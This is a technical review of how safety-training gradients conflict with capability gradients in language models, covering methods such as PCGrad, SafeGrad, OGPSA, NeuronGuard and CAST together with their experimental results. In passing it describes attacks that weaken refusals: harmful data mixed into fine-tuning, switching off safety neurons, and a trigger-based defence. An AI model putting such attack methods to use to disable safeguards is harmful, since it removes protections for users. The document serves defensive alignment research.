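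*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) provides a check on how r grows with the amount of data. In a model with 35 million weights, two gradients of the same loss had a cosine of 0.41 when each was computed from one small batch, 0.85 with eight batches each, and 0.98 with 64. The formula 1/(1 + c/K), where K is the number of small batches per gradient, matches all three figures when c is set to about 1.4.

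Larger models and other losses will need different amounts of data. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, gradients from 200 examples had an average cosine of 0.847 with gradients from 1,000, though the 200 may have been among the 1,000, which would raise the cosine. *GradAlign* (2026) estimated cosines between reinforcement-learning gradients twice, with different random seeds. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.30 with 32 sampled answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. With only 32 answers per problem, repeating the estimates would therefore rank the problems by conflict in a substantially different order.

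If a score is indistinguishable from zero, the correction doesn't change that, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies both the score and the width of its interval by five. When r is close to zero, error in r can push the corrected cosine outside the range from −1 to 1, and the only remedy is more data. Raising r from 0.25 to 0.9 takes 27 times as many examples, and raising it from 0.16 to 0.9 takes about 47 times as many. The correction is also invalid if the two losses share examples, because their errors are then no longer independent.

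### Agreement weight by weight

The cosine adds up billions of products, one for each weight. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, ask instead how likely it is, for each individual weight, that the two true gradients have the same sign. They assume that each measured entry ĝ equals the true entry plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The probability that the true entry is positive is then

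φ = Φ(ĝ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, provided positive and negative values were equally plausible beforehand. The two signs agree if both entries are positive or both negative, so

probability of agreement = φ_A φ_B + (1 − φ_A)(1 − φ_B)

If one measured entry is one standard deviation above zero and the other is half a standard deviation above zero, the probability that their true signs agree is only 0.63.

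They estimate σ from the running average of squared gradients that Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, keeps for every weight. This average includes the squared signal as well as the noise, so it probably overstates σ and moves the probabilities towards one half.

Dine and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, using one loss for unlearning and another for the data to keep. During one step on a VGG16 network, the signs of the two gradients probably agreed for about a quarter of the weights and probably disagreed for another quarter, and the rest were uncertain. This even split is weak evidence of real structure, because even if both true gradients were zero, the formula would give a quarter of the weights a probability of agreement below 0.41 and another quarter a probability above 0.59.

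The measured inner products shrank from around ±10⁻⁵ to ±10⁻¹⁰ during unlearning, which the team took as support for assuming an average of zero. But shorter gradients alone could explain the drop, and the angle between the gradients can't be calculated from these figures without the gradients' lengths.

Ignoring the noise can sharply reduce accuracy, but the size of the drop depends on the unlearning method. One version updated only the weights whose measured signs agreed. With an unlearning method that combines gradient ascent and ordinary training, it cut a ResNet18's test accuracy on house-number images to 76.0%, compared with 94.8% when the method updated every weight. Two versions that used the probabilities kept accuracy above 93%. With a different unlearning method, the version that ignored the noise lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.2%.

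### The step the optimiser takes

The first-order rule assumes that training moves the weights directly against the gradient. Adam does something else. It averages recent gradients, then divides the step for each weight by the square root of that weight's running average of squared gradients, so weights with habitually large gradients move less than plain gradient descent would move them. If m_i is the resulting multiplier for weight i, and we leave aside the averaging over recent steps, then

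change in loss B ≈ −η Σ m_i g_A,i g_B,i

Adam's multipliers can reverse the sign of the inner product. In the example with g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 2), the ordinary inner product is −3 + 2 = −1. If Adam multiplies the first weight's step by 0.1 and the second's by 1, the sum becomes −0.3 + 2 = 1.7, so a step on A now lowers loss B.

Rescaling can create conflict as well as remove it. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) studied networks that learn to solve differential equations, where separate losses measure the fit to the equation and to its boundary conditions. At every step, a gradient-surgery method found a direction that would raise none of the losses, and the optimiser then turned it into the actual step. Under plain gradient descent, no step conflicted with any loss. With momentum, which carries past gradients forward, between 51% and 86% of steps conflicted with at least one loss,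 and with Adam between 13% and 65% did, depending on the equation and the number of losses. Language models may well behave differently, although the argument is not specific to physics.

A score meant to predict the effect of Adam should therefore include Adam's multipliers. *Selecting Repetition Counts* rescales both gradients, and so compares the directions of two Adam steps. A score meant to predict how a step on one loss changes the other should rescale only the gradient that produces the step. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the optimiser's rescaling into a projection for unlearning.

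Including the multipliers makes the measurement noisier. In the 35-million-weight model, rescaling cut the agreement between two single-batch gradients of the same loss from 0.41 to 0.059. According to the fitted curves, reaching an agreement of 0.9 takes about 13 small batches for the plain gradients and about 176 for the rescaled ones. The result also depends on the saved optimiser state. Across four states, the alignment between two bodies of text shifted and could turn negative. Developers often release a model's weights without Adam's running averages, so outsiders often have to estimate them, preferably from gradients on the data planned for training.

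### LoRA and full weights

LoRA also changes what the score measures, because it restricts how the weights can change. It writes each adapted weight matrix as W₀ + UV, where W₀ is the original matrix and U and V are thin matrices that LoRA adds. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the chain rule gives G Vᵀ as the gradient for U and Uᵀ G as the gradient for V. Training usually starts with U at zero and V random. The gradient for V is then zero, and the gradient for U contains only the part of G that lies along V's few random directions. At the start, a LoRA score therefore roughly estimates the full-weight score for the adapted matrices from a random sample of directions. Once training has changed U and V, the sample is no longer random.

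*Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) uses the term "normal gradient" for the part of the full gradient that LoRA can't reach. Conflict confined to that part has no first-order effect on LoRA training but would appear in a full-weight score. *LoFT* (2025) describes two further differences between LoRA and full-weight training. LoRA updates both U and V, so their product changes by an extra term proportional to η², and Adam's running averages refer to a low-rank space that shifts during training.

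It is less clear whether LoRA makes conflict worse. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) argues that it does, since a low-rank update leaves less room to satisfy several objectives. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite pattern in the gradients. Steele trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the examples that human annotators agreed on to those they disputed. The cosine between the two groups' gradients stayed near 0.80 under LoRA of rank 4, but fell from about 0.95 to about 0.25 under full fine-tuning. However, the loss on the disputed examples rose only under LoRA.

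Steele's explanation is that the low-rank space can't fit both groups at once, so the problem would be lack of room even though the gradients agree. Whatever the cause, the training that worked better for both groups had the lower cosine. So it isn't safe to compare LoRA and full-weight scores, or to substitute one for the other. A developer who plans to use LoRA should measure the score on the LoRA weights at the start and, ideally, again after some training.

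### Several capabilities at once

Conflict can cancel out across abilities, just as it can within a mixed safety set. For example, a model with three weights might have a safety gradient of (−2, 2, 1), a mathematics gradient of (1, 0, 0) and a biology gradient of (0, 1, 0). The safety gradient's inner product with the sum of the other two is zero. But its cosine is −0.67 with the mathematics gradient and 0.67 with the biology gradient, so safety training would damage the model's mathematics and improve its biology.

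The remedy is to measure how much of the safety gradient lies in the span of the capability gradients, meaning all the directions that combinations of them can produce. The Gram–Schmidt procedure turns the capability gradients into perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_k of length 1. It takes them in order, subtracts from each whatever lies along the earlier ones, and rescales the remainder. The score is then

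share = [ (u₁ · g_A)² + … + (u_k · g_A)² ] / |g_A|²

In the example it is (4 + 4)/9, or 0.89. With only one capability gradient, the share is simply the squared cosine.

Sun and colleagues use the same kind of capability subspace to modify safety updates. Zhou and colleagues define entanglement in unlearning as the length of the part of the forget gradient that lies in the span of the retain gradients, measured in the optimiser's geometry. Dividing the square of that length by the squared length of the whole forget gradient, in the same geometry, gives the share, which, unlike the length itself, does not depend on how steep the loss is.

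The share also measures how much progress on safety a developer gives up by avoiding any effect on the measured capabilities. Suppose the developer removes the part of the safety gradient that lies in the span. To first order, a small step along the rest changes none of the measured capability losses, and it lowers the safety loss by (1 − share) times as much as the original step would at the same learning rate. In the example, a developer who avoids affecting mathematics and biology gives up 89% of the progress on safety.

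That is a stricter requirement than avoiding damage to abilities, because the share has no sign. It counts directions in which safety training would improve an ability as well as those in which it would damage one, so a high share indicates overlap but not necessarily conflict. The sign of the safety gradient's inner product with each capability gradient shows whether training would improve or damage that ability.

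Both kinds of error described earlier also affect the share. With n equally important dimensions, k capability gradients account for about k/n of a random direction's squared length by chance. For 50 gradients and 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.05, and it rises with every gradient added. Noise shrinks a share more than it shrinks a cosine. With one capability gradient and the agreements of 0.25 and 0.16 used above, a true share of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.01, before adding chance overlap.

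When two capability gradients nearly coincide, what remains of the second after subtracting the first may be mostly noise. Sun and colleagues discard remainders below a set length. For measurement, a sensible test is to recompute the gradients on fresh batches and check whether the remainder reappears.

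## Removing the conflict during training and seeing what improves

A conflict score predicts the effect of one small step. Researchers can test whether conflict matters over a whole training run by removing the conflicting part of the gradient at every step and comparing the result with ordinary training. If conflict does lasting damage, the altered run should produce a model that is safer at the same level of capability or more capable at the same level of safety.

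### Gradient surgery in multi-task learning

Many later methods build on PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Yu and colleagues designed it for networks that learn several vision or robot-control tasks at once, and researchers have since applied it to unlearning. Yu and colleagues did not think conflict was harmful on its own, because a small step against the average gradient still lowers the average loss. They expected damage when, in addition, one gradient is long enough to dominate the average and the combined loss has high curvature along the step. The first-order rule then overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the damage to the other.

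PCGrad targets the conflict itself. Each training step works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of each task's loss.
2. Take one task's gradient and compare it with the other tasks' gradients, in random order.
3. Whenever the inner product is negative, subtract the part that lies along the other gradient.
4. Do the same for every task, add up the results and pass the sum to the optimiser.

The subtraction in the third step is

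g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

In the earlier two-weight example, where g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 2), the projection changes g_A to (2.8, 1.4) and g_B to (−0.7, 2.1). Each new gradient is at right angles to the other task's original gradient. The new gradients sum to (2.1, 3.5), whereas ordinary training would use (2, 3).

With only two tasks, the same step can be written as a weighted sum. If d is the negative inner product of the two gradients, then

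g_A′ + g_B′ = (1 + |d|/|g_A|²) g_A + (1 + |d|/|g_B|²) g_B

A two-task PCGrad step is an ordinary step on a weighted sum of the two losses, with weights that change from batch to batch. PCGrad raises both weights, and raises the weight of the shorter gradient more. In the example, the weights are 1.1 and 1.2.

Yu and colleagues proved that one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than one ordinary step if the curvature and learning rate are high enough and

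cosine ≤ −2 |g_A| |g_B| / (|g_A|² + |g_B|²)

The right-hand side is −1 when the gradients have equal lengths and approaches zero as the lengths diverge. At a cosine of −0.05, one gradient would have to be about 40 times as long as the other to meet the condition. PCGrad may still help when these conditions fail, but the theorem is no reason to expect much from it when conflict is weak and the gradients are of similar length.

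CAGrad, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, addresses a different weakness. PCGrad can stop wherever two gradients are exactly opposed, even if the average loss could still fall. CAGrad instead looks near the average gradient g₀ for the direction d that does the most for whichever task gains least:

maximise the smallest g_i · d, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c |g₀|

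Setting c to zero gives ordinary training, and any c below 1 guarantees that training approaches a point where the average loss is flat.

Protecting the task that gains least can backfire when the tasks are not equally important. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives a small example with two preference losses. CAGrad's correction protected the low-priority objective and had a cosine of −0.46 with the gradient of the weighted loss it was supposed to reduce. Capping the weights that CAGrad could assign raised the cosine to 0.98.

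### Would a weighted sum have done as well?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. Two 2022 studies tested whether well-tuned ordinary training could match such methods.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, starting with French and Chinese. For ordinary training, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect on average as changing the weights in a sum of the two losses. The final losses formed a trade-off curve, showing the best French result at each level of Chinese performance. They then trained models with PCGrad and four other specialised methods, using the same batch size and number of steps and tuning the learning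 rate for all of them. The results of every specialised method fell on the curve, so none improved on ordinary training. In most runs, the weights these methods implicitly gave the two languages barely changed during training.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added the losses together without tuning how much each one counted. Where it helped, they used standard regularisation, such as early stopping, penalties on large network weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. No specialised method consistently beat this approach in image classification or reinforcement learning. They argue that the specialised methods work partly as regularisers, by reducing overfitting.

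If a model trained with projection beats one trained on an equally weighted sum, a different weight might have produced the same gain, so the projection model should be compared with the whole curve of results from different weights. *Upsample or Upweight? (2024)* suggests that multiplying a loss by a weight makes the gradients noisier, so it is probably fairer to trace the curve as Xin and colleagues did, by changing how often each kind of example appears.

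In the translation experiments, altering the gradients to reduce conflict did not move the trade-off curve, so conflict probably wasn't what set the limit in these models. Making the network deeper did move the curve and improved both languages. When Xin and colleagues paired French with Romanian, for which they had far less data, the training losses traded off as before. That trade-off did not carry over to unseen text, where a single mixture was best for both languages.

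### Conflict without a trade-off

Two losses can conflict even when one setting of the weights is perfect for both. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and the losses

L_A = 5x² + 0.5y²

L_B = 2.75x² + 4.5xy + 2.75y²

These are the quadratic losses ½θᵀAθ and ½θᵀBθ, where θ = (x, y), A = diag(10, 1) and B = [[5.5, 4.5], [4.5, 5.5]]. Both are zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, so minimizing one does not require raising the other. Each loss is a valley with ten times as much curvature across it as along it, but the two valleys run in different directions.

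At (−0.4, 1) the gradients are (−4, 1) and (2.3, 3.7), with an inner product of −5.5 and a cosine of about −0.31. A gradient step on loss A alone with η = 0.05 raises loss B from 1.39 to 1.74. But a step on the sum of the two losses lowers A from 1.30 to 0.79 and B from 1.39 to 0.80, and each further step reduces the weights' distance from the origin by at least a fifth. The gradients conflict along about a sixth of all directions from the origin, no matter how close the weights are to it.

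The same example shows how gradient surgery can appear to help by removing conflict when it has only taken a longer step. From (−0.4, 1), an ordinary step on the sum lowers the total loss from 2.69 to 1.59, and a PCGrad step lowers it to 1.31. The two steps point in almost the same direction, but the PCGrad step is about 30% longer. An ordinary step with a 30% higher learning rate also reaches 1.31, so PCGrad's lower loss is not evidence that conflict was holding the model back.

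If the true cosine between the safety and capability gradients is −0.3, some small step would still lower both losses, so training has not yet reached a real trade-off. This is hard to check in practice because batch noise can make exactly opposed gradients look only weakly opposed.

It is also unclear how conflict changes with model size. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflict is common in vision models and small language models but rare in large language models, whose task gradients are mostly aligned or close to orthogonal. *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) found more conflict in larger versions of one vision model, but these didn't necessarily perform worse, so a higher conflict score in a bigger model need not mean a worse trade-off.

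### SafeGrad: protecting refusals from harmful data

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models risk receiving harmful training examples along with ordinary ones. Yi and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training examples, mostly from an ordinary task such as judging the sentiment of sentences, with some harmful requests and harmful answers mixed in. They measured the cosine between the gradient from the customer's data and the gradient from a separate safety dataset:

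| Harmful share of the customer's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The steady decline is roughly what we would expect, because the gradient of a mixed dataset is the average of its examples' gradients. Its inner product with a fixed safety gradient therefore changes linearly as harmful examples replace harmless ones. The measurements show that training a model to comply with harmful requests opposes training it to refuse them, but they show no conflict between refusal and the ordinary task. Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken refusals, even when the cosine is near zero.

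SafeGrad alters only the customer's gradient. If u is that gradient and a is the safety gradient, then whenever u · a is negative,

u′ = u − (u · a / |a|²) a

step direction = −(u′ + ρ a)

where ρ is the weight on safety, normally 1. If the inner product is not negative, u stays as it is. The main version of SafeGrad uses a reference-model loss for safety.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with different shares of harmful data, then gave it 1,000 harmful prompts and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was unsafe. They compared SafeGrad with four other defences. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data. Lisa alternates between customer and safety data and discourages large changes to the weights. BESA trains the model to behave safely when a secret trigger is present, then adds the trigger to prompts when the model is in use. PTST leaves out the safety instructions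 during fine-tuning and restores them afterwards.

| Method | Unsafe answers with 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers with 25% harmful data | Average sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| BESA | 5.0% | 22.5% | 93.6% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad also worked as a defence in tests on other models. Averaged over Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it left 4.2% of answers unsafe, compared with 12.6% for PTST, the next best defence.

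It is harder to tell how much of this comes from removing conflict. When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's formula is equivalent to

u′ + ρ a = u + (ρ + |u · a| / |a|²) a

so the projection simply gives the safety gradient more weight. With gradients of equal length and a cosine of −0.05, the weight rises only from 1 to 1.05. But if the customer's gradient is 100 times as long, it rises to 6. A reference-model loss has a very short gradient while the model is still close to its reference, so the increase may be large early in training.

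An experiment that varies ρ with the same safety loss but no projection is still missing. Yi and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 100 with the projection switched on. Larger values lowered the share of unsafe answers from 4.4% to as little as 3.4%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. At a weight of 100, the projection probably adds little, which suggests that a heavily weighted sum without it would be nearly as safe and lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

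The choice of safety loss also mattered. With only ten safety examples, SafeGrad left 31.5% of answers unsafe when it used cross-entropy on refusals and 4.6% when it used the reference-model loss. Both versions projected the gradients, so the projection can't explain the difference.

With plenty of safety examples, the cross-entropy version of SafeGrad did much better. At 20% harmful data, 11.7% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 32.7% for SafeInstr, which also trains on written refusals. Projection may not explain this gap, because the two methods also weight safety very differently. Adding 100 safety examples to 1,000 customer examples makes safety about 9% of SafeInstr's data, whereas SafeGrad gives a safety batch the same weight as a customer batch at every step.

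SafeGrad reached 66.2% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, compared with 60.0% for undefended fine-tuning. Protecting refusals shouldn't by itself make a model better at mathematics. More likely, the reference-model loss kept the model closer to its original state and limited the damage from fine-tuning on a small dataset. That would be the kind of regularisation that Kurin and colleagues suspected in other methods.

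### OGPSA: protecting abilities from safety training

OGPSA, the method of Sun and colleagues, protects useful abilities while the model learns to refuse, so it bears more directly on whether safety and capability are separable. It uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. At regular intervals it recomputes a gradient from each set, and from every safety gradient it removes the part that lies in the span of the two:

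g_safe′ = g_safe − Σ (g_safe · u_j) u_j

where the u_j come from the Gram–Schmidt procedure. SafeGrad and PCGrad act only when the inner product is negative, but OGPSA removes the overlap whatever its sign.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with written refusals and then with DPO. StrongReject measures the models' resistance to two jailbreaks, and WildChat measures how often they refuse toxic requests from real conversations. IFEval tests whether they follow precise instructions, SimpleQA tests how well they answer short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests them on language tasks with deliberately misleading wording.

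| Test | Qwen: before safety training | Qwen: ordinary safety training | Qwen: OGPSA | Llama: before safety training | Llama: ordinary safety training | Llama: OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
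| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

The strongest result is on IFEval, where OGPSA recovered nearly all of the 12 points Qwen lost in ordinary safety training and more than half of the 24 Llama lost. This reduced Qwen's safety only slightly. Llama became less likely to refuse toxic WildChat requests, though its scores on two other refusal tests rose.

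The headline figure is less convincing. Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the average gain over the starting model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a tiny change in a very low score counts heavily. The change from 0.3% to 3.3% on SimpleQA accounts for more than all of Llama's improvement. Without SimpleQA, OGPSA beats ordinary training by only 1.4 points for Qwen and trails it by 2.8 points for Llama. Sun and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the average alone.

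OGPSA might help simply because it changes the model less. Sun and colleagues include a baseline that roughly checks this by averaging the weights of the original and safety-trained models. For Qwen, averaging scored 73.4 on StrongReject and 60.4 on IFEval, both worse than OGPSA, so smaller changes don't fully explain OGPSA's results on that model. For Llama, averaging kept more of the IFEval score than OGPSA did, at 62.1, but did worse on StrongReject, at 83.3.

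Other experiments, on Qwen after training on refusals alone, tested which directions matter. Ordinary training left SimpleQA at 0.8 and IFEval at 57.3:

| Protected directions | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| Helpful answers only | 1.2 | 58.0 |
| Truthful answers only | 3.7 | 62.9 |
| Both | 3.6 | 63.0 |
| Both, computed once at the start | 1.0 | 58.0 |
| Mathematics problems only | 3.4 | 60.6 |

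Protecting the wrong direction, or an outdated one, had almost no effect, which is fairly good evidence that the benefit comes from particular directions and not from projection in general. But a gradient computed from mathematics problems restored factual recall, which has little to do with mathematics. The truthful answers and the mathematics problems may share a general direction, perhaps one connected with giving a definite answer. If so, OGPSA may be preserving a style of response that safety training suppresses, and the experiment would show less about factual knowledge than it appears to.

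Sun and colleagues leave gradient-conflict diagnostics to future work, so their results don't show whether a larger conflict score would have predicted a larger benefit. They also acknowledge that the guarantee is first-order and that protection depends on the reference data. OGPSA raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in 10,000 general examples took over four hours and weakened the safety training considerably, but they tried only one mixture. A fair comparison would vary the proportion of general data, as Xin and colleagues do, and test whether OGPSA beats the resulting curve.

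### NeuronGuard: the same losses with and without projection

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) ran the on-and-off comparison that SafeGrad lacks. Its method makes refusals harder to disable by spreading them across more of the network. Every 200 steps, it identifies the neurons that best distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, switches off the top 5% in each layer, and trains the model to refuse without them. At the same time, the model learns an ordinary task, such as sentiment classification.

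Gao and colleagues report that the task and safety gradients conflicted in "a large fraction" of steps, without giving a percentage. This is weak evidence of real opposition, because batch noise alone would make about half of all steps conflict if the true gradients were at right angles. When a conflict occurs, NeuronGuard picks one gradient at random and removes its component along the other. Gao and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same losses, and attacked each model by removing its safety neurons.

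| How the gradients were combined | Sentiment accuracy | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Both gradients projected, as in PCGrad | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| One gradient projected, chosen at random | 0.92 | 0.04 |

This initially looks like the clearest case for removing conflict. The plain sum left the model close to guessing on a two-way choice, while the random rule almost matched the 0.93 scored by a model with no defence.

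The middle row makes that reading doubtful, because projecting both gradients also removes the conflict but barely improved accuracy. When the gradients conflict, the random rule's average step from any given weights is exactly halfway between the plain sum and the PCGrad step. It is unclear why a rule that averages two poor options should do so much better than either. Gao and colleagues say they project only one gradient to avoid shrinking the update, but projecting both gives a longer combined step than projecting one when the two gradients have similar lengths and conflict only moderately.

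Tuning may explain part of the result. Gao and colleagues used one learning rate and averaged over ten random seeds. Xin and colleagues found that results varied six to seven times as much with the choice of a sparse learning-rate grid as with the random seed, so ten seeds at one learning rate don't rule out a badly tuned baseline. Gao and colleagues also tried different weights on the safety loss, but only with projection.

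### Controls for direction and step length

None of these three safety studies reports a control with random directions or matched step lengths. Both controls matter because a projection changes the gradient's length as well as its direction. For example, when OGPSA removes 10% of the safety gradient's squared length, the remaining gradient is about 5% shorter and makes less progress on safety. Shortening the ordinary gradient by the same amount is a poor control, because Adam cancels most of the effect of scaling the gradient by a constant. Lowering the learning rate, or stopping ordinary training when it reaches the same safety loss, is a better control.

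Adam can also undo the projection, because SafeGrad projects the gradient before the optimiser rescales it. Conflict can then return in the resulting update, as it did in *Gradient-Update Mismatch*. An experiment should therefore measure both the projected gradient and the update the optimiser applies.

In a model with billions of weights, a single random direction overlaps so little with any gradient that removing it has almost no effect. Ponkshe and colleagues avoided this problem by working with the weight changes from completed training and removing a fixed fraction of the directions in each weight matrix. Removing random directions took away about as much of the change as removing the directions most prominent in alignment training, so the amount removed did not bias the comparison.

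Harmfulness fell at a similar rate whether Ponkshe and colleagues removed the alignment directions or random ones, but mathematical accuracy fell faster when they removed the alignment directions. Without the random control, the drop in harmfulness could have looked like evidence that the alignment directions were specific to safety. They did not alter gradients during training, so their result doesn't show that SafeGrad or OGPSA would fail the same test.

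Switching the projection off is easier, and *ORPG* (2026) did so in reinforcement learning with two rewards on mathematics problems. Summing the conflicting gradients instead of projecting them lowered accuracy by 1.20 percentage points, to 65.5%. But the projection gives priority to correctness, so some of the gain from projecting may come from giving correctness more weight.

A more complete experiment would compare the projected run with a curve of ordinary runs at different weights, each with a tuned learning rate. It would also include a control run that removes an equally large part of the safety gradient, but along the gradient of an unrelated loss, such as next-token prediction on recipes. If only the projected run beats the curve, the improvement probably comes from removing interference with the protected capabilities. If the control run beats it too, regularisation is the likelier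 cause.

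## Finding where in the network the conflict sits

Safety and capability gradients can conflict strongly in one part of a network even when their cosine over all the weights is zero or positive, because that cosine averages over the parts.

### How the average hides conflict

Suppose we divide the weights into blocks, such as layers or attention heads. (Some unlearning methods divide each weight matrix by direction instead.) The inner product of two gradients is the sum of their inner products in each block, so

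whole-model cosine = w₁ cos₁ + w₂ cos₂ + …

where cos_k is the cosine within block k and

w_k = |g_A,k| |g_B,k| / ( |g_A| |g_B| )

A block gets more weight when both gradients are long there. The weights w_k sum to at most 1, and to exactly 1 only if both gradients spread their length across the blocks in the same proportions. If the safety gradient is long mainly where the capability gradient is short, the whole-model cosine will be close to zero regardless of the angles within the blocks.

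Here is a model with two blocks of two weights each:

| | Safety gradient | Capability gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −3 | −0.6 |
| Block 2 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 6 | 0.6 |
| Whole model | (1, 2, 3, 1) | (1, −2, 1, 3) | 3 | 0.2 |

Block 2 counts twice as much as block 1, so the whole-model cosine is positive. To first order, a safety step with η = 0.1 lowers the safety loss by 1.5 and the capability loss by 0.3. If the developer finds that the conflict is in block 1, freezes that block and raises η to 0.15, the safety loss still falls by 1.5, but the capability loss falls by 0.9, three times as much as before.

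*Recon* (2023) used this idea in vision networks that learn several tasks, giving each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflict. This is harder for safety, because a chatbot would have to classify a prompt as harmful or harmless before selecting a copy. Freezing the conflicting parts during safety training avoids this problem.

### A conflict score for each attention head

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes the freezing approach with CAST (conflict-aware sparse tuning). Its blocks are attention heads. Each layer of a language model has several heads, which work in parallel to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's query matrix helps determine which earlier tokens it draws on. CAST scores and trains only the query matrices, so it provides no information about the rest of the network, including the feed-forward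 layers that hold most of the weights.

The score has two parts. The first is the conflict between the gradient from 500 harmful prompts and the gradient from 500 MMLU questions, both taken before safety training:

O = (1 − cosine) / 2

O is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they are opposed.

The second part, sensitivity, estimates how much the model depends on the head. Cai and colleagues switch off one head at a time and record how far accuracy on MMLU and the refusal rate on harmful prompts change. They then rank the heads by each change, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compute

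S = exp( ability rank − safety rank )

The final CAST score is C = O × S, so a head can score high even if its gradients do not conflict. For example, a head with perpendicular gradients, an ability rank of 0.9 and a safety rank of 0.1 scores 0.5 × 2.23, or 1.11, while a head whose gradients do conflict, with a cosine of −0.5, an ability rank of 0.2 and a safety rank of 0.8, scores only 0.75 × 0.55, or 0.41.

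The published values of S don't seem to fit this formula. Two rankings of the same heads should have the same average, so S should be below 1 for many heads. But even the quarter of heads with the lowest S averages 1.12 or 1.13 in all three models. The averages match what e raised to a single rank would give if the ranks were spread evenly from 0 to 1. That could happen if switching off most heads had no measurable effect on refusals and those tied heads were all ranked zero, in which case S would contain almost no information about safety.

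Sensitivity also takes longer to measure than the gradients, because it requires rerunning the model with each head switched off, while one backward pass gives the gradients for every head. At the reported rate of about 67 seconds per head for 100 examples, measuring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take around 19 hours on one processor.

### Training a quarter of the heads at a time

Cai and colleagues sorted the heads by score into four equal groups and safety-trained one group at a time with LoRA, leaving the others frozen. For comparison, they also trained a random quarter of the heads and, in a separate run, all of the heads. Every run used the same 10,000 examples, half harmful prompts and half harmless. They measured general ability as the average score on two multiple-choice tests and two mathematics tests, and safety as the average rate at which the model resisted three sets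 of harmful prompts.

| Heads trained | Llama: ability | Llama: safety | Qwen: ability | Qwen: safety | Mistral: ability | Mistral: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.10 | 67.22 | 76.89 | 57.33 | 35.47 | 50.11 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.02 | 91.79 | 54.83 | 77.32 | 19.27 | 70.22 |
| Random quarter | 57.81 | 94.43 | 70.47 | 78.56 | 30.86 | 66.07 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.34 | 92.62 | 73.29 | 81.50 | 32.54 | 65.14 |
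| All | 36.78 | 90.61 | 49.91 | 88.67 | 26.07 | 73.03 |

In all three models, training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads preserved more ability than training the highest-scoring quarter, but only 1.7 to 3.5 points more than training a random quarter. On Qwen and Mistral, the score was more useful for identifying heads to avoid, where training the highest-scoring quarter left ability 12 to 16 points below the random result.

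The lowest- and highest-scoring quarters had similar safety gains on Llama. On Qwen, the lowest-scoring quarter did better on both safety and ability, which makes Qwen the clearest success. On Mistral, the lowest-scoring quarter gained 15 points of safety and the highest-scoring quarter gained 20, so some of the ability that the lowest-scoring quarter preserved may reflect weaker safety training.

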